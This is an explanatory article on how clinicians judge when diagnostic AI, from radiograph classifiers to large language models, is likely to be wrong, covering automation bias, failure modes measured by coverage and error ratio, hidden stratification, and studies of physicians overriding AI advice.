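# How clinicians learn when a diagnostic AI is likely to be wrong, and how that knowledge can be written down

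## Diagnostic models and the clinician who checks them

A diagnostic model is software that proposes a diagnosis, a ranked list of diagnoses or a finding on an image. Some are image classifiers, which sort scans or photographs into categories. Others compute a risk score from a patient's record. The newest are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in prose. Research on diagnostic models began in the 1950s, and in 1959 Ledley and Lusted argued that such programs should be tested on difficult written cases. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues recount in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2026) that researchers have applied that test ever since, to statistical programs, systems of hand-written rules, symptom checkers and now language models.

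A clinician normally still makes the decision about the patient. The United States Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls the clinician the "final filter", who accepts, rejects or revises the software's output. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have oversight measures that let people monitor them and step in. Both approaches assume that clinicians are good reviewers, but AHRQ doubts that they always are. Clinicians have to watch for errors, often with little insight into how the model reached its conclusion.

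### What the clinician sees

Some diagnostic AI tools highlight an area of a chest radiograph in colour and label the suspected finding, sometimes with a confidence score. This is the easiest kind of output to check because the radiologist can look at the same spot and form an opinion. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI and describe similar tools that helped trainee radiologists find hip fractures and gave doctors outside radiology something like a second reader for emergency chest films.

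On a hospital ward, the output may be an alert in the electronic record that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff have no spot to look at, only a single warning, drawn from many measurements, about something that may not have happened yet. They must decide whether to start tests and treatment. One evaluation of such a system, included in the review by Strong and colleagues, measured how often an alert led to action and how often staff began the sepsis protocol.

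A language model usually answers with a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually ranked by likelihood. Doctors make the same kind of list to decide which tests to order and which dangerous conditions to rule out. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues printed several of these lists side by side in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the preprint of their later paper. One patient had Langerhans-cell histiocytosis, a rare disease in which immune cells of one type build up in the organs, in this case the lung and liver. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, suggested nine conditions. Seven were variants of one explanation, an excess of eosinophils (a type of white blood cell), and the correct diagnosis was missing. OpenAI's later model o1-preview ranked it first. One case cannot establish that GPT-4 regularly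 made this kind of mistake, but it shows that a wrong list can read sensibly and contain only real conditions, with no obvious sign of the error.

### Accepting and overriding

Whatever form the output takes, the clinician can accept it or override it by setting it aside. An override helps the patient if the model was wrong and may do harm if it was right. The clinician can therefore make two opposite mistakes, accepting a wrong output or overriding a correct one.

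Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other available evidence conflicts with it. According to AHRQ, time pressure and heavy workload make this more likely, and hospitals often introduce diagnostic software to relieve a heavy workload. AHRQ distinguishes automation bias from automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system poorly, especially when it is highly reliable. As a model becomes more accurate, clinicians may therefore check it less carefully and miss the few errors it still makes.

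Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and override or overlook a correct suggestion. A public radio report, KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved at first and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was not working. The model, using the patient's records, pointed instead to a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, and it was correct. A team satisfied with its own explanation could easily have dismissed that suggestion.

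There is some sign that this happens. Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 50 generalist physicians worked through six diagnostic cases. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% scored by physicians with only conventional resources. Six cases is a small sample, and the comparison does not distinguish physicians who rejected a good answer from those who never got one from the model. In either case, most of what GPT-4 could have contributed did not reach the physicians' answers.

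General advice to trust the model more, or to trust it less, will not fix this, because reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. Clinicians need to know when to trust it. Designers have tried to help by adding explanations to the output, such as heatmaps over a suspicious region, similar past cases or confidence scores. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies of such features. In 38 of them, explanations made the output easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. But 22 studies, including some of those 38, found that the format matters, and that some styles of explanation added mental effort or made users think the output was more certain than it was.

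### How anyone knows that the model was wrong

Judging whether an output is wrong requires a reference standard, which is the evidence that counts as the truth about a case, such as a biopsy, later follow-up or the verdict of an expert panel. For the emergency patients in their study, Brodeur and colleagues had two senior physicians independently read each complete record, including follow-up visits, and write down the final diagnosis. The physicians then settled their disagreements in person.

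Reference standards also contain errors. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), clinicians reviewed 71 cases from a public collection of emergency records and corrected the listed diagnosis in 13 of them, or 18%. Libnanews is a minor outlet and the figure comes from one collection, but wherever a reference standard contains errors, some of a model's answers will be wrongly marked as incorrect or correct.

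Two figures describe how well a model's yes-or-no output, such as a mark or an alert, matches the reference standard. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model leaves unflagged. Suppose a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reads 1,000 radiographs, 50 of which show a cancer. It will mark 45 of the 50 with cancer and 95 of the 950 without, so only 45 of its 140 marks, about a third, are right. A radiologist who overrides two-thirds of the marks may therefore be rejecting only wrong ones, even though both figures are high.

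A ranked list needs a different measure, because it can contain the right diagnosis without putting it first. Brodeur and colleagues used the Bond score, which runs from 0 (nothing on the list is close to the right diagnosis) to 5 (the list includes the exact diagnosis). In one case, the patient was infected with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, and o1-preview's list scored 5 even though it ranked cutaneous anthrax first and the true infection third. The accuracy percentages reported for language models therefore depend a good deal on whether the researchers counted the whole list or only the first diagnosis.

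### Language models by late 2026

The models had become very good at diagnosing written cases. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. They then gave o1, the full version of the model, the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. Physicians scored its lists and those of two experienced doctors without knowing who or what had written each one. o1 listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 67.1% of patients at triage, when a nurse first judges how urgent the case is, 72.4% after the emergency physician's examination, and 81.6% at admission to a ward or intensive care. The better of the two doctors reached 55.3%, 61.8% and 78.9%, so the gap had nearly closed by admission.

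The o1 model dates from December 2024, and newer systems score higher on tests of this kind. In October 2026 Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a program in which several language-model agents act as a panel of doctors. One asks questions, another orders tests, and a third disputes the others' conclusions. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very complicated published cases, while generalist physicians working alone with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. The comparison included no specialists, who would handle such cases in practice. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 78.9% of the cases without the panel, so much of the system's accuracy came from the underlying model. Libnanews reports that the system correctly diagnosed 80% of emergency cases and the physicians 47%.

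These tests leave out much of medicine. Brodeur and colleagues used only text, so the model didn't have to interpret scans or see whether a patient was in distress. Clinicians had already tidied many of the cases for teaching, and the patients came from internal and emergency medicine. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior physicians, conceded to KIOS that the model would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. In Microsoft's exercise, the consultation was a written simulation, and when the case file didn't answer a question, software could generate an answer that nobody had observed in the patient. Neither study tested whether patients fared better. Strong and colleagues found this to be typical of the field, where researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task and seldom measured what happened to patients or hospitals.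 The model also worked alone in the experiments by Brodeur and colleagues, so its score doesn't show how well a clinician would have caught its mistakes.

### The average and the patient at hand

All of these percentages are averages, but a clinician has to decide about one patient. A model that is right in 88% of cases might be right in 95% of ordinary cases but in only 40% of patients who have one particular combination of symptoms. If *p* is the share of patients with that combination, then 0.95 × (1 − *p*) + 0.40 × *p* = 0.88, so *p* is about 0.127, or about 127 of every 1,000 patients.

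| | Patients | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 873 | 829 | 44 |
| Cases with the difficult combination | 127 | 51 | 76 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 880 | 120 |

A clinician who knows only the 88% figure will trust the model equally in both groups, which is slightly too little for the ordinary cases and far too much for the others. About an eighth of the patients account for 76 of the 120 errors, or nearly two thirds. A clinician who can recognise the combination in a patient knows to doubt the model in those cases and can mostly rely on it in the rest.

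A clinician who doubts the model's diagnosis still has to find the right one. If she overrides the model for all 127 patients, she rejects 51 right answers along with the 76 wrong ones. The patients benefit overall only if her own diagnoses in that group are right more than 40% of the time, which may not be the case for a rare disease she has never seen.

The numbers in the table are invented, and real errors may cluster less neatly, or in ways that no user could describe. But real averages do hide such differences. The accuracy of o1 rose by more than 14 percentage points between triage and admission, so a single figure for "emergency patients" would have misled a nurse at triage. A model with a higher average can also do worse on some cases. On 70 published cases that both models attempted, Brodeur and colleagues found o1-preview better than GPT-4 on 17, equal on 48 and worse on 5. They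 also warn that performance may vary with the diagnosis, the patient's characteristics and the place of practice, none of which they examined. A clinician who uses one model every day with one hospital's patients might learn something about those differences that no published score contains.

Whether such knowledge can make a clinician better at checking the model depends on three questions. Can she tell when the model is wrong from things she can recognise before anyone has established the diagnosis? When it is wrong, can she tell what the right answer was? Can she pass on what she knows in a form that a colleague who has never seen the model fail could use and test?

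## What makes a set of errors a failure mode

A failure mode is a recognisable kind of case in which a model errs more often than it does overall, and in a similar way each time.

"Recognisable" means that a clinician can tell that a patient belongs to the group before anyone knows the diagnosis. She usually relies on a symptom set, which is a combination of symptoms, signs and patient characteristics. "Heart attacks that the model misses" is a real set of errors, but she cannot recognise one without already knowing the diagnosis. The model must also make errors more often in this group than it does on average, because any model makes some mistakes in any large group of patients. Finally, the errors must resemble one another. If they are unrelated, the clinician learns to be careful with these patients but not what to look for.

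### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a model lists possible diagnoses for each of 1,000 emergency patients and omits the right one in 120 cases. Forty of the 1,000 patients are over 70, have diabetes, and arrive with nausea, sweating and fatigue but no chest pain. For these patients the model lists gastroenteritis, reflux and viral illness. The right diagnosis is missing for 24 of them, and 18 of those 24 are having a heart attack.

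This group meets the definition. Staff can see the patients' age, diabetes and symptoms on arrival. The model is wrong for 60% of them, compared with 12% of all patients. It suggests the same list of diagnoses each time, and in three quarters of the errors the list leaves out the same disease. The list still has some merit, because it is right for the other 16 patients.

### Coverage and error ratio

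Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding whether a pattern is worth teaching to a model's users. Call the cases that fit the pattern *G*, all the cases the model got wrong *W*, and all the cases it got right *C*. Then:

coverage = |*G* ∩ *W*| / |*W*|

error ratio = |*G* ∩ *W*| / |*G* ∩ *C*|

The vertical bars mean "the number of cases in", and ∩ means the cases in both groups. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall within the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs divided by the number of right ones among the cases that fit the pattern. It can be greater than 1, and a ratio of 1 means the model is wrong in half of those cases.

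For the forty older patients, coverage is 24/120, or 20%, and the error ratio is 24/16, or 1.5. The table compares these figures with those for other ways of describing the same 1,000 cases.

| Pattern | Cases | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every emergency patient | 1,000 | 120 | 880 | 100% | 0.14 |
| Nausea | 300 | 60 | 240 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Over 70, diabetes, nausea, sweating, fatigue, no chest pain | 40 | 24 | 16 | 20% | 1.5 |
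| One wrong case, described down to the last detail | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8% | no finite value |

Half of the model's errors occur in patients with nausea, but four out of five lists for these patients are right, so a doctor who doubted all of them would mostly be doubting good advice. The group's higher error rate is also mostly due to the forty older patients. Without them, the model is wrong about 36 of the remaining 260 patients with nausea, or 14%, which is close to its overall error rate.

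The last row has the opposite problem. Describing one wrong case so precisely that no other patient fits gives a very high error ratio, but no future patient will fit the description either. A useful pattern must cover enough cases to come up in practice and have an error ratio high enough to justify the extra doubt.

How high a group's error rate must be to count as a failure mode depends on the use. Stringham and colleagues note that an error ratio of 0.33, or one wrong answer in four, might seem too low to warn people about but may deserve attention in medical diagnosis. They suggest agreeing on thresholds with the people affected, or testing a range of them. A fixed threshold can also fail to distinguish between groups when a model is weak on all of them. With a cutoff of 0.5, every mathematics subject they checked counted as a failure pattern for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Comparing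 each group with the model's own average avoids this problem.

Neither formula accounts for harm. A missed heart attack and a missed stomach bug each count as one error, so a pattern with low coverage may deserve more attention than a common but harmless one.

Even with a pattern this strong, rejecting the list for all forty patients would discard 16 correct lists. The pattern gives a doctor a reason to check for a heart attack before accepting the list, and any written criterion for these patients would have to require that check rather than automatic rejection.

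### Errors that only look like failure modes

A clinician can learn almost nothing from a single error about how often the model errs in similar cases. Suppose she has seen it fail in two of five patients with a certain rash. If the model is wrong 12% of the time whatever the symptoms, it will still fail in at least two of five patients about 11% of the time, so she has grounds only for suspicion. At least three failures in five would happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time, but a busy department sees many sets of symptoms. Among 200 sets with five patients each, about three would have that many failures by chance, and people would remember those. At the same 12% error rate, the model would be expected to make about five errors in the forty older patients, far fewer than the 24 it made.

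Random variation is a particular problem with language models because they choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, use "repeatability" for the agreement between answers under identical conditions. They ran 518 exam-style cases and 90 real cases of rare disease through three models, 100 times for each of five prompts. On the exam cases, they found no significant difference in GPT-4's repeatability between right and wrong diagnoses under four of the five prompts. A model can therefore repeat a wrong answer consistently, so a doctor shouldn't take repetition as confirmation.

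A model can also get nearly the same score each time it takes a test while changing many of its answers. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, GPT-3.5 took the same 335-question exam five times and scored between 60% and 62% each time, but it changed between a fifth and a third of its answers from one attempt to the next. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of AI in cancer treatment planning, cites one study in which only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent across repeated queries, and another in which all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were consistent. These are all old models, and the figures come from different tasks.

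A model can have a failure mode even if its answers to the same case vary from run to run. Suppose it leaves out the right diagnosis in six runs out of ten for patients with a particular symptom set, and in one run out of ten for everyone else. A doctor who gets a bad list and asks again may well get a good one, and may dismiss the first as a fluke. She would be right to call it noise if the model left out the right diagnosis equally often for all patients, but the error rate for these patients is six times as high. The evidence for a pattern is therefore a rate across many patients, ideally with several runs for each, because a single answer, good or bad, can't show whether the pattern exists.

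Repeated runs on the same input can also show whether the errors can be described more precisely. If the same patients get wrong lists every time, some further detail may set them apart from the rest, but if the errors move from patient to patient, no further detail about the patients will predict them. Inconsistency may also be more common in some kinds of case. *Could ChatGPT and co. replace forensic experts?* tested chatbots on medical liability cases and found that repeated requests led to conflicting conclusions in 5 of 27 groups. Four of those five concerned the most complex cases.

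Some cases are hard for both models and doctors, as triage cases were in the emergency study by Brodeur and colleagues. Anyone can recognise a triage case, but unless the model's errors on these cases resemble one another, its lower score justifies only general caution.

Subtle hip fractures are a borderline case. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures on X-rays but only 90% of the 38 that a radiologist had classed as subtle. The model's errors on subtle fractures are more frequent than average and all of one kind, missed fractures. But nobody can know that a fracture is subtle until someone has found it, so the group isn't recognisable in advance. If a radiologist could recognise it, it would count as a failure mode even though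 people struggle with the same films, because the definition compares the model with its own average, not with human performance. The knowledge would help her less, though, because a second look might fail for the same reason as the first, and she might need a better scan.

A model is biased against a group of patients when it does worse for them because of who they are, for example their age, sex or ethnicity, across many complaints and often in different ways. The invented example is near the border between a bias and a failure mode because its symptom set includes age. Suppose that 240 of the 1,000 patients are over 70 and that the model is wrong about 44 of them, or 18%, compared with 10% of younger patients. The failure mode explains the whole difference if, without the forty patients who fit the pattern, the model is wrong about 20 of the remaining 200, or 10%. A warning to distrust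 the model for everyone over 70 would then be far too broad. If the model were instead wrong about 18% of the remaining 200, it would be biased against older patients, and the symptom set would explain little of the difference. Older patients bear the harm in both cases, so calling the problem a failure mode doesn't make it fair.

### Where failure modes come from

Image classifiers learn from labelled images, and one label often covers several different things. "Lung cancer", for instance, includes solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung and near its edge. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the presence of these unrecognised subgroups hidden stratification. A model can learn the common subgroups well and a rare one badly, with little effect on its average score.

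In their hip-fracture data, 81 of the 643 fractures were through the neck of the thigh bone, and the model found 91.1% of these. It missed about 7, out of roughly 12 missed fractures overall, so the group's coverage was nearly 60%. Its error ratio was only about 0.1, but this was five times the overall figure. With a model this accurate, an error-ratio threshold of 0.33 would have excluded the group that accounted for most of the misses.

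Sometimes the labels are less accurate for one subgroup. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also looked at a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". When a radiologist checked them, 92% of the films with fractures were labelled "abnormal", but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease were. A model trained on these labels did worse on degenerative disease, with an AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.91 overall. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random film with the finding than to a random film without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this gap was unlikely to matter much to patients, because degenerative joint disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

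The researchers were far more worried about a misleading cue in a set of chest X-rays. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung with air trapped around it, and doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. In the test set, 80% of the films with a pneumothorax also showed a drain. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. Measured separately, the AUC was 0.94 for films with a drain and 0.77 for those without. When the model marked a film as positive, it was right 90% of the time if there was a drain and 60% if there wasn't, so the ratio of wrong marks to right ones rose from about 0.11 to 0.67. The model seems to have relied partly on signs of treatment, and so it did worst for the untreated patients, who are in the most danger. This pattern is easier to use than one involving subtle fractures, because anyone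 can see whether a film shows a drain.

Missing context is a third source, especially for language models, which have only the patient information that someone supplies or that they request. If nobody mentions that a patient has diabetes, a list of stomach complaints may be a reasonable answer given the information supplied. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that 21 models became more accurate with comprehensive information but did poorly at listing possible diagnoses when information was lacking. Models also may not warn the user. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), researchers removed the correct option from medical questions and gave models a way to abstain, but the models remained highly confident and failed to abstain.

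Missing context can also make a model look wrong when it isn't. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (Liu, Wang and He, 2026) reviews comparisons between AI and tumour boards, the meetings at which cancer specialists agree on treatment. In one study of 179 patients with colon cancer, ChatGPT agreed with the board 70.4% of the time, and most of the disagreements arose because it tended to recommend more treatment. This pattern is consistent, but the disagreements aren't necessarily model errors. Boards sometimes overruled the AI because of a patient's wishes or other illnesses, which the AI's input had left out, and boards make mistakes too. Anyone who counts disagreements with colleagues as model errors can therefore find a pattern that partly reflects how those colleagues make decisions.

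### Patterns in how language models reason

Language models also fail to request available context. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex cases of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds, running from the first clinic visit to the final treatment plan, and the models had to request test results one at a time. They obtained about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, often leaving genetic results unread. Models that obtained more of the information tended to be more accurate.

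For 17 of the models, the researchers could read the full reasoning, which is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. They examined 1,008 of these evaluations and found 93 reasoning errors in 89 of them (8.8%). The most common types were search satisficing (stopping the search once a plausible explanation is found), premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too early) and anchoring (sticking to a first impression). Invented patient information was rare. The researchers rated ten of the errors as highly severe and none as likely to harm a patient directly.

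The 8.8% is not the share of diagnoses that were wrong. Across the 32 models, only 41.6% of final-round diagnoses were fully correct, and most of the others were partly correct. Reasoning that reads well can evidently still lead to an incomplete or wrong conclusion, so a clinician who checks only whether it sounds sensible will miss many errors.

Anchoring and premature closure are also types of mistake, but a failure mode needs to identify a type of case. A doctor who knows that a model sometimes settles too early still can't tell which patients it will do this with. The individual cases give some indication. In one, a slow-growing leukaemia had turned into an aggressive lymphoma, and all 30 models that began with the right diagnosis kept it to the end. In two others, acute myeloid leukaemia had come back after treatment, and 44 of 48 initially correct diagnoses were no longer fully correct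 by the last round, usually because the model named the right broad disease but left out details such as the genetic subtype. "Relapsed acute myeloid leukaemia, subtype incomplete" has the right form for a failure mode, but it rests on only two patients, however many models were tested on them.

The rate of reasoning errors also varied widely between models, ranging from 1.7% each for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM 5 to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B. With about 60 evaluations per model, that is a range of one to 16 faulty evaluations. Claude Opus 4.5 later corrected all six of its initial misdiagnoses, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of its 14. A doctor who had learned to expect anchoring from one of these models could be quite wrong to expect it from the other.

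Script concordance testing, which medical schools use to examine reasoning under uncertainty, provides clearer evidence of a recurring error. Each question describes a patient and a suspected diagnosis, then adds one new fact. The test-taker says whether the fact makes the diagnosis more likely, less likely or neither, and the score depends on how a panel of experts answered. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues collected 750 such questions. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, compared four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 senior physicians. The 2025 *NEJM AI* version covered ten models. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, and the models did not match senior residents or attending physicians. Models tuned for step-by-step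 reasoning gave too many extreme answers.

About 30% of the questions added a fact that should have changed nothing. According to McCoy's interview in The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, the models treated about 90% of these facts as significant. ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* (2025) adds that the models tried to justify the irrelevant facts instead of dismissing them. If the 90% figure is right, the error ratio on these questions is about 9, far higher than for the forty older patients in the invented example. The models also make the same mistake each time, changing their estimate when they should leave it alone.

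It is less certain whether a clinician could use this pattern. She would have to recognise that a fact is irrelevant to know that the model is likely to misuse it, and recognising this is easy for an experienced doctor but harder for a student. The model's justification may make it harder still. McCoy told The Gateway that he worries about models explaining a mistake persuasively enough to convince the user. The test questions also contain far more deliberate distractions than an ordinary patient record might, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

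More recent work suggests that models still have trouble with new information. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used records of intensive-care patients to test how models revise a risk estimate. When a model's estimate changed, giving it an earlier judgment to build on increased its prediction error more often than it reduced it. Models also responded more strongly to signs that a patient's breathing was getting worse than to matching signs of improvement, and changing the prompt did not make their updating reliable. A doctor can recognise an improving patient before the outcome is known, and would then expect the model to give too little weight to the improvement. This pattern is closer to a usable failure mode than a general warning about anchoring. But the models were estimating a risk, so anyone calculating an error ratio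 would first have to decide how far off an estimate must be to count as wrong.

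## Two ways to catch a wrong suggestion: knowing the disease and knowing the model

Suppose one of the forty older patients in the invented emergency department is having a heart attack. The model gives its usual list (gastroenteritis, reflux and viral illness), and two doctors reject it. Dr Osei has looked at the patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. It shows changes typical of a heart attack that nothing on the list would explain. Dr Lind hasn't seen the ECG, but she has used the model for a year and knows that it often gives this list for such patients when they actually have a heart problem.

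Dr Osei is using case knowledge, which is knowledge of medicine and the patient that shows a suggestion is wrong, whether a person or a model made it. Dr Lind is using model knowledge, which is knowledge of the mistakes a particular model tends to make. This gives her a reason to doubt a suggestion before anyone has worked out the case.

The two kinds of knowledge differ in when they apply. If a junior colleague had proposed the same three diagnoses, Dr Osei would reject them for the same reason, but Dr Lind's year with the model would not help her judge the colleague's suggestions. If the hospital replaced the model, Dr Osei could assess the new model's suggestions as before, but Dr Lind's knowledge might no longer be useful. The table shows how each doctor would react with only one kind of knowledge.

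| Situation | Dr Osei (case knowledge) | Dr Lind (model knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong list, patient fits the pattern, ECG abnormal | Rejects it | Doubts it |
| Wrong list, patient fits the pattern, no ECG yet | Has no reason to object | Doubts it and asks for an ECG |
| Wrong list, patient doesn't fit the pattern, ECG abnormal | Rejects it | Accepts it |
| Right list, patient fits the pattern, ECG and blood tests normal | Accepts it | Doubts it |
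| Wrong list from a colleague, ECG abnormal | Rejects it | Has no particular reason to object |

Real doctors have some of both, and they need both. The model's list is right for 16 of the 40 patients who fit the pattern, so Dr Lind has grounds to doubt it but not to throw it out. She still needs evidence from the patient. The two kinds of knowledge combine according to a standard rule of probability:

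odds that the list is wrong, after a test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the test result is when the list is wrong than when it is right. A doctor uses case knowledge to estimate this ratio and model knowledge to set the odds, before the test, that the list is wrong. For patients who fit the pattern, those odds are 24 to 16, or 1.5. A doctor who knows only the model's overall record would start from 120 to 880, or about 0.14.

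Suppose the ECG shows a faint change that is three times as common when the list is wrong. Dr Lind's odds that the list is wrong rise to 4.5, a probability of 82%. The doctor who knows only the overall record arrives at 29% and may well let the list stand. If the ECG change is obvious, with a likelihood ratio of 100, the two doctors reach 99% and 93% respectively, and both will reject the list. Knowing the model therefore matters most when the evidence from the patient is weak or hasn't arrived. This is common in emergency departments, where even the first ECG of a patient with a heart attack can look normal.

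### The error boundary

Dr Lind knows her model's error boundary, the name Bansal and colleagues gave in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) to the line between the cases a model handles well and those it does not, as a user could describe it. They argued that the results of a person working with an AI depend on both the AI's accuracy and the person's mental model of it. This mental model is her working idea of when the AI errs, which she uses to decide when to override it.

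Bansal and colleagues pointed out that a boundary is easier to know when someone can describe it briefly and when the AI errs consistently on the wrong side of it. The boundary around the forty older patients is hard to know on both counts, because it takes six facts to describe and the model is still right 40% of the time inside it. Dr Lind's own version may be cruder, perhaps "old, diabetic and sick to the stomach", and she would then doubt some lists she should trust.

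Also in 2019, Cai and colleagues published *Hello AI*, for which they interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a model's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for a particular prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the model's known strengths and limitations, what its designers had built it to do best, and what its "point of view" was. They compared this with what they knew about colleagues whose second opinions they sought. A pathologist who knows that a colleague grades tumours severely can allow for that when reading the colleague's report.

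The interviews are good evidence that clinicians want model knowledge, but they can't show that clinicians can acquire it or use it well, because the pathologists were just being introduced to the assistant.

### Why a count of rejected errors is not enough

In a typical experiment on wrong advice, clinicians judge a set of cases with help from an AI that is wrong about some of them, and researchers count how often the clinicians reject the wrong advice. For the patient with the heart attack, Dr Osei and Dr Lind would get the same mark as a doctor who distrusts computers and rejects all their advice.

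Counting how many right suggestions clinicians accept helps identify doctors who reject everything. If two doctors each reject 80% of wrong suggestions, but one accepts 90% of right suggestions and the other accepts only 20%, only the first can tell right suggestions from wrong ones. These counts still don't show whether she did so by reading the ECG, knowing the model, or both.

Many studies compare diagnostic accuracy with and without the AI instead of counting how often doctors accept its suggestions. Accuracy is a looser measure, because a doctor can reject a wrong suggestion and then make a different mistake, or replace her own wrong diagnosis with the model's. In both cases her accuracy is zero before and after, so it doesn't show whether she accepted the suggestion.

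### Experience and wrong advice

The largest of the recent experiments concerns skin disease. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. Researchers from MIT and Columbia University worked together on the experiment, and each university publicised the results in 2026, so the two announcements describe the same study. *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics.

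The members of the public each classified 12 photographs as showing either a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about ten and wrong about two. With the model's help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The gain came from the photographs the model got right. On those it got wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 to 21.1 percentage points, depending on how the model presented its answer.

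The physicians had a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, with help from a model that was right about 79% of the time. Its suggestions raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis from 11.5% to 33%. When the model was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed. Orson Xu, the lead author, offered an explanation that rests on case knowledge. He told Zewe, in the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that doctors come to the AI's answer with an opinion of their own and use what they have learned in medicine to judge it.

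It may be true, but the numbers support it less than they appear to. Physicians working alone got only 11.5% of first diagnoses right, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy very little, while the members of the public started near 70% and could lose much more. Because the physicians' own diagnoses were usually wrong, some may have resisted the model's errors by keeping their own.

The physicians also resisted many of the model's correct answers. With its help, about 33% of their first diagnoses were correct, although the model was right about 79% of the time. For nearly half of the photographs, the model had the right answer and the physician put something else first. The share of lists that contained the right diagnosis rose from 16.1% to about 60%, so many physicians did add the model's answer lower down. That is sensible when they can't confirm a suggestion from a photograph, but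 it is closer to general caution than to an ability to spot errors.

Comparing the physicians with less experienced people on the same task is more informative. Xu and colleagues showed 320 medical students the same photographs the physicians had seen, and found that more of the students than the physicians were "deferential", meaning they gave right answers only when the model was right. After adjustment for other differences, the gap was about seven percentage points. Knowing more about skin disease went with a difference of about the same size. Columbia DBMI credits clinical experience, but the result for skin knowledge suggests that knowledge of the subject mattered as well as years in practice.

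Neither the students nor the physicians had used this model before, so the physicians' advantage can't have come from familiarity with how it tends to behave. This is the best reason to attribute that advantage to case knowledge.

The definition of deference can, however, include people who ignore the model. Suppose a physician ignores it completely and has an 11.5% chance of being right about any photograph. She has a 78% chance of getting both photographs in any given pair wrong. If the model also got those two wrong, and she gets another photograph right, the definition counts her as deferential. Less accurate people are therefore more likely to meet the definition whether or not they follow the model. This weakens another of the study's findings, that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8% compared with 72.5% among members of the public).

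Whether doctors commit to an answer before or after seeing the AI's seems to matter, although it made no significant difference to final accuracy. In half of the experimental conditions, participants had to commit before seeing the model's answer, and in the other half they saw it at the start. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. A doctor who sees that answer first may never form an independent view to check it against, which would make knowledge of the case less useful for catching errors. In the 2025 abstract, the researchers wrote that presenting the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong. In the published abstract, listed by Stanford University, they write only that it "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

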